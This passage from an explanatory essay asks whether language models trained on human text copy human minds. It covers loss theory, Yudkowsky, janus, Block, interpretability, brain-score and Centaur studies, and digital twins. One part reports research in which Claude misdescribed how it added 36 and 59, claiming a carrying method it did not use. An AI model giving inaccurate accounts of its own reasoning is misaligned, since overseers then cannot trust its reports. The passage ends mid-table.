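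Even Schons's central figure for a human assumes that prices keep falling, since he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices. It also assumes that researchers find a way round the recording problem. He expects that for any brain larger than a cubic millimetre, they will have to infer much of what the neurons do from their structure and molecules, using rules learned in small animals. He calls this speculative and is surprised that so few people are working on it.

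## What a language model copies from human text

The networks that predict the activity of a fish's neurons learn from recordings of its brain, while a language model learns from what people have written. Its developers choose a rule for scoring its predictions instead of specifying what a good writer is like, and that rule determines what a perfect model would do.

### The score and the best possible model

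Suppose a letter contains the words "The wedding is on", and the next token is "Saturday". If the model assigned "Saturday" a probability of *q*, its loss on that token is −log₂ *q* bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for a probability of 1/8, and zero for a probability of 1. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole collection of text.

Let *p*(*w*) be the share of such passages in which the token *w* really comes next. The average loss is then the cross-entropy of *p* and *q*:

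*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ *q*(*w*)

Adding and subtracting log₂ *p*(*w*) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

- *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ *p*(*w*)
- KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

*H*(*p*) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is. KL(*p*‖*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's. Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy doesn't depend on *q*. The divergence can't be negative. Its negative is Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*), and since ln *x* is at most *x* − 1 for any positive *x*, this sum is at most Σ (*q* − *p*), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if *q* and *p* agree on every token, so the loss is smallest when the model's output distribution is the same as the text's.

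For example, suppose "Saturday" follows in three quarters of the passages and "Sunday" in the rest.

| Model's probability for "Saturday" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.00 |
| 75 per cent | 0.81 |
| 99 per cent | 1.67 |

The model that is nearly certain of the likelier day does worst. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises against describing these models as predicting the "next best word". The program that draws each word often alters the network's probabilities first, for instance by dropping all but the most likely words. Even a perfect model would then never produce some of the rarer things people write.

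Arora and Goyal, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), point out that no model can get its loss below the entropy of human text. They add that the loss alone doesn't show how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's error. To find out, someone would have to study how people continue the same passages. Larger networks and more text reduce only the error, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). But the entropy depends on what the model has read so far. If one page of a letter gives the date of a wedding, the day of the week on a later page is no longer uncertain.

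Real models only approach the ideal. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a model's predictions would converge on the true probabilities given enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), OpenAI researchers described the loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks predictably as models grow, and interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data. However, Yan, Wei and colleagues report in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the law predicts. Their experiments with 32 models suggest that only one of three components of the loss follows the law.

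Even a perfect model would match only the collection it was trained on. The OpenAI researchers also trained models on one set of photographs and tested them on another. By their analysis, a model that had learned the first set exactly would still have an extra loss on the second, equal to the divergence between the two sets. The same holds for text, where *p* describes the writing that developers collected. A prolific blogger counts for far more in that collection than someone who writes three letters a year.

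### A mixture of writers

Since many people wrote the collection, *p* isn't the distribution of any one of them. If *a* stands for a writer, the rules of probability give

*p*(*w* | text so far) = Σ *P*(*a* | text so far) × *p*ₐ(*w* | text so far)

*P*(*a* | text so far) is the probability that *a* is the writer, given the text up to this point, and *p*ₐ is that writer's own habit. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) similarly describes a document as starting from a hidden context that influences every word. In its example, the context is "friends in a bar", which makes "beer" and "wine" more likely. A model that used only the last few words would miss the bar context and might continue with a three-course menu.

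Suppose there are only two writers, A and B, and at first they are equally likely. After "I'd love a cup of", A continues with "tea" 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and otherwise both write "coffee". An earlier phrase in the text is four times as likely to come from A as from B. The odds are therefore four to one that A is writing, or a probability of 0.8, and the ideal prediction for "tea" is

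0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Predicting "tea" with a probability of 74 per cent gives the lowest average loss, 0.83 bits, although neither writer chooses tea at that rate. A model that assumed A was the author and predicted 90 per cent would lose 0.98 bits on average. More evidence about the author brings the prediction closer to one person's habit. A second, independent phrase that also favoured A by four to one would raise the probability of "tea" to 85 per cent.

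An ideal predictor usually writes like one particular person rather than an average person, because each word it draws becomes part of the text and counts as evidence about the writer. If it draws "tea", the probability that the writer is A rises to 97 per cent, and the next time a drink comes up, "tea" has a probability of 88 per cent. If it draws "coffee", the probability that the writer is A falls to 31 per cent, and "tea" has a probability of 35 per cent the next time. After a few more choices like this, the text will usually read like A's or like B's. Over many runs, about four texts in five would read like A's and one like B's.

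The formula describes only outputs, so a network could match it without representing a writer internally. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence that real models distinguish between writers. In its experiments, a model speaking as its usual Assistant character said whether it had written various passages, including some it had produced in ten other roles. The harder a passage was for the Assistant to predict, compared with the role that had produced it, the less likely the Assistant was to claim it (a correlation of −0.88). The paper suggests that the model may be comparing two hypotheses about the author, much as in the calculation above. The result fits that idea, but roles played by a model may be easier to tell apart than people.

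### What a page leaves out

Suppose Anna writes a six-line letter to her cousin. As she writes, she thinks about a quarrel and decides not to mention it. An invitation with a photograph of a house lies in front of her, and a headache makes her want to finish. Her first sentence sounds cold, so she crosses it out and opens with congratulations instead. The letter she posts doesn't show her unspoken thoughts, what she saw, the state of her body or her edits.

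An emulation of Anna would go through some version of all of it. A language model can learn about such things only where they affect somebody's words. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) examines how much any system could learn about what speakers mean from the distribution of their words alone. There must be a limit, because two populations could write exactly the same things equally often even if people in one decline invitations mostly out of resentment and people in the other mostly because they are tired. Their texts would have the same *p*, so the best possible predictor would be the same for both, and no amount of text would reveal which population had written it.

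People write a great deal about their private motives in diaries, novels and letters, so what is missing from Anna's letter may appear in someone else's account of a similar refusal. A model can learn from such accounts that polite excuses sometimes hide resentment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described pretraining data to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He was unsure whether pretraining also gives a model anything like emotion, and recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

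Developers now train the most capable models on images and sound as well as text. This adds some of what people perceive, but not what Anna saw as she wrote.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in item 32 of his *List of Lethalities* (2022) that human words reveal only part of the surface of human thought, and that nobody can put the rest into a dataset. He therefore thinks it is hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely by imitating what people say. He makes an exception for a system powerful enough to contain intelligences that figure people out, but says it would no longer really be working as an imitation of human thought.

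Yudkowsky is right that words leave out most of what goes on in a person. This is a serious obstacle to copying Anna, but a weaker reason to doubt that a system trained on words could become powerful. As he argued a year later, an ideal predictor could need skills that no writer ever displayed. The exception may therefore be the norm for very good predictors. Today's systems are a poor test of the claim because their developers also use other kinds of data and reinforcement learning.

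### When prediction is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that pretraining on human text doesn't limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. He says that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it, because the writer may have used information that the predictor hasn't seen.

His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. To write a line, someone picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633, 89, 97". A predictor is given 8,633 and has to find the factors. A person can do this on paper, but if the product has many hundreds of digits, no known method would let an ordinary computer finish in a reasonable time. Lists of hashes raise the same problem. A hash function turns text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible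 to reverse. Anyone can compute the code and then write it in front of the original text, but a predictor given the code first would have to reverse the function to predict the text.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce examples that another network can't distinguish from real ones. Such a network could invent its own primes and multiply them, as the writer did. A language model in pretraining gets no credit for a different line that is just as good. This explains the post's title, where an "imitator" only has to produce convincing human text. In the broader sense used here, a predictor that reproduces people's output distribution is also an imitation.

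Yudkowsky's other examples are more ordinary. The results section of a scientific paper contains numbers that researchers got by running an experiment. A rap battle may take someone an hour to write, while a network has only a fixed number of steps to predict each token. People also make mistakes, and a model has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to play you, errors included, without having to be as error-prone herself.

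How much intelligence could help a model predict what comes next depends on whether the earlier text already determines it. A hash practically determines the text it was computed from, so if the hash comes first, the entropy of the text is almost zero and nearly all of a real model's loss on it is avoidable in principle. For a text of 20 random letters, that loss is about 94 bits. A predictor with unlimited computing power could avoid it by hashing every possible text and checking which one matches.

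Yudkowsky also imagines someone who is asked to make up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He suggests that a sufficiently great mind might read the person's entire social media history and give "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. Perhaps it could, if people are that predictable. But if "mongo" would come next in only one in 10,000 such cases, given everything the mind has read, then one in 10,000 is the ideal prediction, and a mind that habitually gave 20 per cent would do worse. Anna's quarrel is similarly unpredictable if nothing in her letters hints at it.

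Yudkowsky is right that an ideal predictor of human text can need abilities no human has. For real predictors, his argument shows only that improvement beyond the human level would still earn a better score, not that training will produce it, and he concedes that GPT won't factor large numbers. Training works by small improvements, and partly understanding a hash function may not make predictions any better. Models could more plausibly gain superhuman skill by learning to predict the results sections of scientific papers, because knowing a little more chemistry makes the numbers a little easier to predict.

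Yudkowsky overstates his case when he calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being an actual human. One commenter replied that being human, like GPT's task, has no fixed level of difficulty, since a cleverer person does it better. To compare the two tasks, we would have to say how well each must be done. In the comments, Yudkowsky accepted the narrower claim that GPT's task is harder than doing what humans do as well as humans do it, which is enough to answer the people he was arguing against.

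The same commenter objected that a post about the training task can't establish what the trained network is. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. According to predictive coding, a prominent theory, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, yet someone doing a sum isn't thinking about predictions. Yudkowsky infers from the difference in tasks that GPTs probably don't think as humans do. He may be right, but showing it requires evidence about the networks themselves.

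### Does good prediction require understanding people?

In March 2023 Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever said that predicting well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that the patterns in human text exist because people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network has to capture what it is about people that produces those patterns in order to compress them.

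A language model needs general rules because most long sequences of words are too rare to learn by counting. A rule such as "people hide resentment behind practical excuses" improves predictions in letters, novels and court transcripts. This is a good reason to expect a model with low loss to have learned a lot about people.

How detailed a language model's picture of a person has to be depends on the text it predicts. In the example with A and B, the predictor needs the two habits and the probability that A is writing, but not the reason A prefers tea. Predicting longer and more varied texts takes more information about people, but only information about what affects their writing. A model of people also doesn't have to work the way people do. Yudkowsky remarks that a mind predicting how to chip a flint handaxe isn't mostly a process that behaves like a handaxe. An ideal predictor has to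 take account of every fact about writers that the text so far reveals and that bears on the next word. We have to test real networks case by case to find out how many of those facts they have captured.

Sutskever also suggested how a model might surpass its sources. A good enough network, asked what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, might work out the answer from what it knows of ordinary people, even if no such person exists. The cross-entropy result does not support this idea. In the training data, a novelist or an advertiser probably wrote the words that follow a sentence like "Here is the advice of the wisest person who ever lived." An ideal predictor would continue as they do, so the advice might be quite ordinary.

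Sutskever's suggestion depends on how a network generalises to requests unlike anything in its training text, and two networks with the same loss on that text could respond to such requests very differently. By 2025 he had become more cautious, telling Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make such mistakes. He also suspects that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

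### The predictor and its characters

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, centres on the distinction between a language model and the characters in its text. It concerns models that have only been pretrained. Janus calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra. The network is a rule that gives probabilities for what comes next, and the same rule applies to heroes, villains and descriptions of the weather. A villain's threats are therefore poor evidence that the network wants to hurt anyone. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern everyone taking an exam but are not what the exam tests.

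A "simulation" in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense reproduces the outward results of a particular system, such as a brain. Janus instead uses the word to mean running a learned rule forward to see how a text might develop. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes this process exactly. If a model takes the last *L* tokens as input, those tokens are the current state, and each new token pushes out the oldest. The next state depends only on the current one and the random draw, so the process is a Markov chain.

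A language model therefore has a state and a rule for changing it, as an emulation does, but its state is text. Only what is in the text carries over from one step to the next. If the model has written a cool letter from a woman to her cousin and the user asks why its tone is cool, the answer isn't settled until the program draws the words. If the program runs twice from the same letter, the woman may resent an unpaid loan the first time and an insult at a funeral the second. An emulation of Anna would have stored the quarrel over the house in its synapses before she started writing.

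Janus concludes that a predictor can produce characters with any goals and any degree of skill up to its own limits. This follows for an ideal predictor because one set of probabilities has to cover many kinds of writers, including honest people, swindlers and people who can't do arithmetic. A wrong answer may therefore reflect the character more than the network. If the text so far suggests a confused speaker, a good predictor will continue with more confused text, and a different prompt may produce the right answer.

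This is close to Yudkowsky's actress, even though his post ends by denying that GPTs are simulators. Both writers distinguish the predictor from the person it portrays, and both think a predictor could become more capable than anyone it predicts. They differ over which part of prediction is harder. Yudkowsky guesses that working out exactly who is speaking would take more effort than producing that person's next word, so he doubts that a great predictor would consist mainly of a general ability to be anybody.

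Janus also argues that pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering events to make its predictions come true. The text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what it reads next, and each prediction is scored only on the token at hand. This argument describes what the score rewards and doesn't prove that a real network has no aims of its own. Janus makes that claim only for networks that have really learned what the score rewards. Post-training also changes the incentives, because it rewards what a model writes. Marks and colleagues still separate the model from the Assistant in much the same way.

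An ideal predictor could write indefinitely without becoming less like its sources, because text drawn from *p* has the same statistics as the collection. A real model faces a distribution shift, because it reads text from the collection in pretraining but continues from its own earlier words, including any small errors, when it writes. Such errors also add up over a passage. If a model's divergence from human text averages 0.01 bits per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 bits, and a typical human passage is then about 1,000 times as probable under the human distribution as under the model's. Someone who knew both distributions would learn almost nothing about the author from a single word, but two pages of human text would give them strong evidence that a person wrote it.

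## Whether matching human output means working like a human mind

A network could predict human text almost perfectly using a process no person uses. It would then be only weakly equivalent to a person, because strong equivalence requires the same procedure as well as the same outputs. Zenon Pylyshyn, whose *Computation and cognition* (1980) treats thinking as a form of computation, held that a model of the mind must be strongly equivalent to it.

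The procedure here is the program, not the hardware. A strongly equivalent model of Anna doing a sum would go through the same steps as Anna, but it could run on chips and contain nothing like a neuron. Strong equivalence is a stricter standard than imitation but a looser one than emulating every neuron. Such an emulation would also reproduce Anna's steps, because they consist of events in her neurons.

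Strong equivalence is hard to test because a person's steps are hidden, so psychologists look for indirect signs. Someone who adds by the school method takes longer on 36 + 59, where she has to carry a 1, than on 32 + 57, so a good model of her should need extra steps for the first sum too. Psychologists can also ask her how she did it. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that no such evidence can decide between rival models unless the types of state in the models correspond to types of brain state. With language models, researchers can at least examine the model's internal states directly and change one to see what happens.

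### A machine that looks up its conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that produces the right outputs by the wrong procedure, like an enormous version of the lookup table for odd and even numbers of 1s. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one of them always replies sensibly. To give the replies some character, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth.

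Block's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On one popular view, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.
2. People could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a team could in principle list all the sensible ones.
3. A machine that looks up its replies in this list has the capacity that premise 1 describes.
4. The machine isn't intelligent.
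5. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

By "intelligent" Block means able to think or reason at all. He supports premise 4 by pointing out that a programmer thought of every clever remark the machine makes. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. But he says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident. His real reason is that looking up strings is too simple to count as thinking.

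The obvious objection is that the list is too long to exist. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Even if the team wrote only one reply to each remark, the list would have to cover about 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences of user remarks, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how an actual machine works. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is too few to contain Block's list. A long, sensible conversation with it is therefore evidence that it does something other than look up whole replies.

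The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that the sensible replies come from a process that doesn't grow out of control like this. Block thinks Dennett concedes his point by doing so, since the new requirement is about what happens inside the machine. Block also doubts that the amendment is enough. A computer could satisfy it by simulating you, calculating the state of each of your neurons from one moment to the next, and he thinks such a computer is arguably not intelligent. His doubts therefore extend to whole-brain emulations.

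Block sketches an argument that the neuron simulator would manipulate descriptions of your thinking without doing any thinking, but he admits that he hasn't made the full case. In a footnote, he adds that a similar device is unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. Defenders of emulation can accept that test, since Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation by its causal dynamics. But the defenders would still have to persuade Block that relations among numbers in a computer are the right kind.

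### Another way to add 36 and 59

A system that can't store all the answers has to work them out from something more compact. But even a program that compresses human conversation very well may not think as people do. The program that counted 1s was far more compact than any table, and it still used different states from the machine it matched.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the answer was about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Later parts of the network combined the two results to get 95. The model used neither the school method nor a memorised sum, though a large network could learn the method or memorise the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers.

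This works because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number with the right last digit is that close to the estimate. The candidates nearest to the estimate of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The second path has to cover only the 100 combinations of two final digits. The method is compact, but no part of it corresponds to carrying a 1.

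When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People usually explain sums this way, so a model trained on their explanations would be expected to do the same. Pretraining does not require the explanation to match the model's actual calculation.

People also misdescribe their own thinking. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the addition result with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been switched and explain a decision they never made. Like the model, people estimate and remember that 6 and 9 make 15, but the network combines these steps differently. Lindsey's team studied a simplified substitute for the network, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they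 tried.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Neuroscientists have compared language models with brains by giving both the same sentences. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening. They used part of each recording to fit a linear formula that predicted brain activity from a model's internal numbers, then tested the formula on the rest. Because a person's brain responds a little differently each time, they divided each score by an estimate of the best score a model could be expected to reach. In one set of brain scans, the best model predicted nearly all the predictable variation. Models that were better at predicting the next word were generally better at predicting brain activity too.

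The result suggests that brains and language models represent sentences in similar ways, but the formula can be adjusted in many ways to fit the data. The scans covered 627 sentences, while a single layer of the largest GPT-2 model supplies 1,600 numbers for each sentence. Some networks with random weights also scored fairly well, although they had learned nothing about language.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). Brain scans drift slowly, so two sentences read in a row produce similar scans whatever the sentences mean. If researchers assign sentences at random to the fitting and testing sets, most test sentences have a close neighbour in the fitting set. With random assignment, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did. When the team kept neighbouring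 sentences in the same set, the length and position of a sentence and the meanings of its individual words accounted for most of what a trained model could predict.

Other work provides stronger evidence that the likeness is real. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues fitted a model to five people's brain responses to 1,000 sentences. They used it to choose new sentences that should excite or quieten the brain's language areas, and these worked in people whose responses hadn't been used to fit the model. A measure of closeness in time couldn't have picked out such sentences. But this shows only that the model contains information about what excites these areas, which could be how surprising or well formed a sentence is. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found that during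 training, a model's likeness to the language areas follows its grasp of grammar more closely than its knowledge of the world or its reasoning.

These scores can be doubted for the same reason as networks fitted to a mouse's neurons, which predict activity without revealing the circuit that produces it. Two systems can contain the same information about a sentence but compute it differently. In the addition example, a brain using the school method and the Claude model would both represent a final 5, and a linear formula could relate the two representations.

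### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Psychology experiments record choices made under controlled conditions, so they are a harder test for a model of the mind than ordinary text is. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues collected 160 such experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, the person's choices and the results of those choices. They trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices, and called the trained model Centaur.

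Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than Llama did. In nearly every experiment, it also predicted them better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for that kind of task. Its average loss, using natural logarithms, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama. Loosely, Centaur gave the choice a person made a probability of 64 per cent, and Llama gave it 56 per cent.

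The team also tested Centaur on tasks that differed from its training data. They replaced the spaceships in a familiar decision task with magic carpets, gave people three options to learn about instead of the two in the training experiments, and added a test of logical reasoning. Centaur still predicted human choices better than Llama. This is good evidence that Centaur had learned something more general than the wording of the experiments.

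Critics doubt that what Centaur learned deserves the word "cognition" in the paper's title. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur* (2025), gave the model a standard test of short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Human forgetting is central to this task because the test measures the limit of short-term memory.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested Centaur with changed instructions. In one condition, they told it always to choose a particular letter. A person would have obeyed, but in some tasks Centaur went on predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It did better with the correct instructions, so they had some effect. Some of its success probably came from patterns in the choices themselves. For example, people often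 repeat an option that has just brought a reward, and a program can use this habit to predict their choices without any description of the task.

Centaur can still be useful to psychologists. Binz's team looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and an existing theory predicted badly, and used them to improve the theory. For this to work, Centaur only has to show how much of people's behaviour is predictable. But the digit test is a clear case of distribution shift. Centaur matched people closely on the kinds of choices it had seen, then far outperformed them where human behaviour depends on a limit that its network doesn't have.

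### A workspace that nobody designed

The best evidence of a shared mechanism comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked inside Claude models for a workspace like the one that global workspace theory attributes to the brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside our awareness, and only a little information at a time enters a shared workspace that they can all use. This is the information we can report, hold in mind and reason with.

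The researchers began with reportability. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, *h*. For each layer *l*, they calculated

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*)

over 1,000 texts, where *t* is the position of a token and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. *J*ₗ gives the average effect that a small change in layer *l* has at the end of the network. Combined with the network's own rule for turning final numbers into words, it converts the numbers in a middle layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. The researchers call the resulting tool the Jacobian lens.

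The lens is designed to find contents the model can report, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising, but they also carry its unspoken reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

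In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model as it processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so the information it used to write Spanish must have been available outside the workspace. This resembles the human division between what we can think about and what we do automatically, as when a fluent speaker follows grammar rules she couldn't state.

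The researchers also removed the ten strongest workspace components at each token. When they did so across enough layers, the model could hardly answer any two-step questions, but it judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less if it could write out its working, which suggests that written working can partly replace the workspace.

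When a larger Claude model, Opus 4.5, computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21 first, 42 some layers later and 49, its answer, near the end. A person working from left to right would reach the same results in the same order. But the model may still do each step with something like the parallel method used for 36 + 59. Whether it follows a human procedure therefore depends on whether we compare the order of the steps or the way each step is done.

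The theory also predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly. To test this, the researchers blended the internal codes for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, activity changed fairly smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, had asked for evidence of this kind. They call the discovery of the workspace a landmark, but say it isn't yet clear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

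Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have a small set of internal contents with many of the functions of a global workspace. They don't claim to have found the brain's whole arrangement of separate specialised processors connected by loops. They say their lens is imperfect, partly because it can detect only ideas with single-token names. It works much better for countries than for small numbers. When they tested swapping one item for another across sixteen kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 when they doubled each swap's strength.

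Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's staff studying Anthropic's models, and Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment. The company has released the code, though, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model. The experiments are more persuasive than brain scores because the researchers changed the models' internal contents and predicted the effect. In a further set of two-step questions, swapping the part of an idea inside the workspace changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger part outside it did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the new idea from re-entering the workspace.

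### Which parts of the human mechanism reappear

Language models seem to have developed the same broad division of labour as human minds. They handle routine work in many places at once and pass a few reportable contents through a common format when a task needs several steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems develop this arrangement because it lets them work out an intermediate result once and use it for many purposes. Alternatively, a network may have learned the arrangement from its traces in the training text, because the people who wrote that text reason in steps and put the results into words. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by training a network on multi-step problems that involve no human text.

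Below this broad level, the resemblance mostly ends. A brain can keep a thought active for as long as needed by passing signals round in loops. A language model passes each token through its layers once, and can compute for longer only by writing more tokens and reading them back. A person's working memory holds perhaps three or four items and fades within seconds. The model's workspace seems to hold about six ideas at a time, spread over its layers, but the model can also use what it computed for any earlier token. That access probably explains how Centaur could repeat 256 digits.

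On the scale that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted, the likeness is therefore closest to level 1, where a model consists of a few large modules. This likeness gives some reason to expect human-like behaviour in tasks that depend on holding an idea in mind and reasoning from it, but little reason to expect human forgetting, tiredness or habits formed over years, except where people have described them in enough detail for a language model to imitate.

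Similar output is weaker evidence of consciousness than similar mechanism. People write constantly about what they feel, so a good predictor of their writing would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. A shared mechanism is harder to explain this way. It matters directly under theories that identify consciousness with a function such as the workspace, but it would settle nothing under theories that require living tissue. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. When they suppressed part of Claude's workspace, its accounts of its own experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years.

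## How well a model trained on records reproduces one person

To make a language model answer as a particular person, developers usually leave its weights unchanged and place that person's records, such as an interview or survey answers, before each new question. Researchers call the result a digital twin. It is the closest thing yet to Moravec's wearable mimic, though it typically draws on only a few hours of material about the person. Some developers also fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on people's answers.

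### Twins built from two-hour interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a language model to simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, following a script sociologists wrote for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. The script covered the person's life story and views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. For each test question, a program gave the language model the person's whole transcript and told it to imitate that person.

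The participants and their twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The twins' answers matched the participants' 68.85 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25 per cent of their earlier answers. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and got 0.85, so they describe the twins as 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves.

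Allowing for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but the scaled figure is easy to misread. Random guessing would get 27 per cent of the answers right, which scales to 0.33. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the interview added 0.14. Scores can also exceed 1. Suppose Anna has a 90 per cent chance of answering yes each time she is asked a certain question. Two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always answers yes will agree with her 90 per cent of the time and score 1.10.

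In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave some twins survey answers as well as the interview. For 200 participants, they compared each twin with a generic one given no information about anyone. Twins with only demographic facts agreed with the generic twin 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent. Twins with both the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic twin 64 per cent of the time and with the real person 73 per cent. The people agreed with themselves 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that rich records can make a model answer more like one person than like people in general.

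The twins did worse at games with real money, such as one in which a player decides how much to share with a stranger. The revised paper reports that none of the twins built by prompting predicted a person's choices more closely than the average of all participants did. Three of its authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

### Twins facing new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on questions less similar to those in their records. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

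Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation shows how well the twins predict which people will answer a question higher or lower than others do.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
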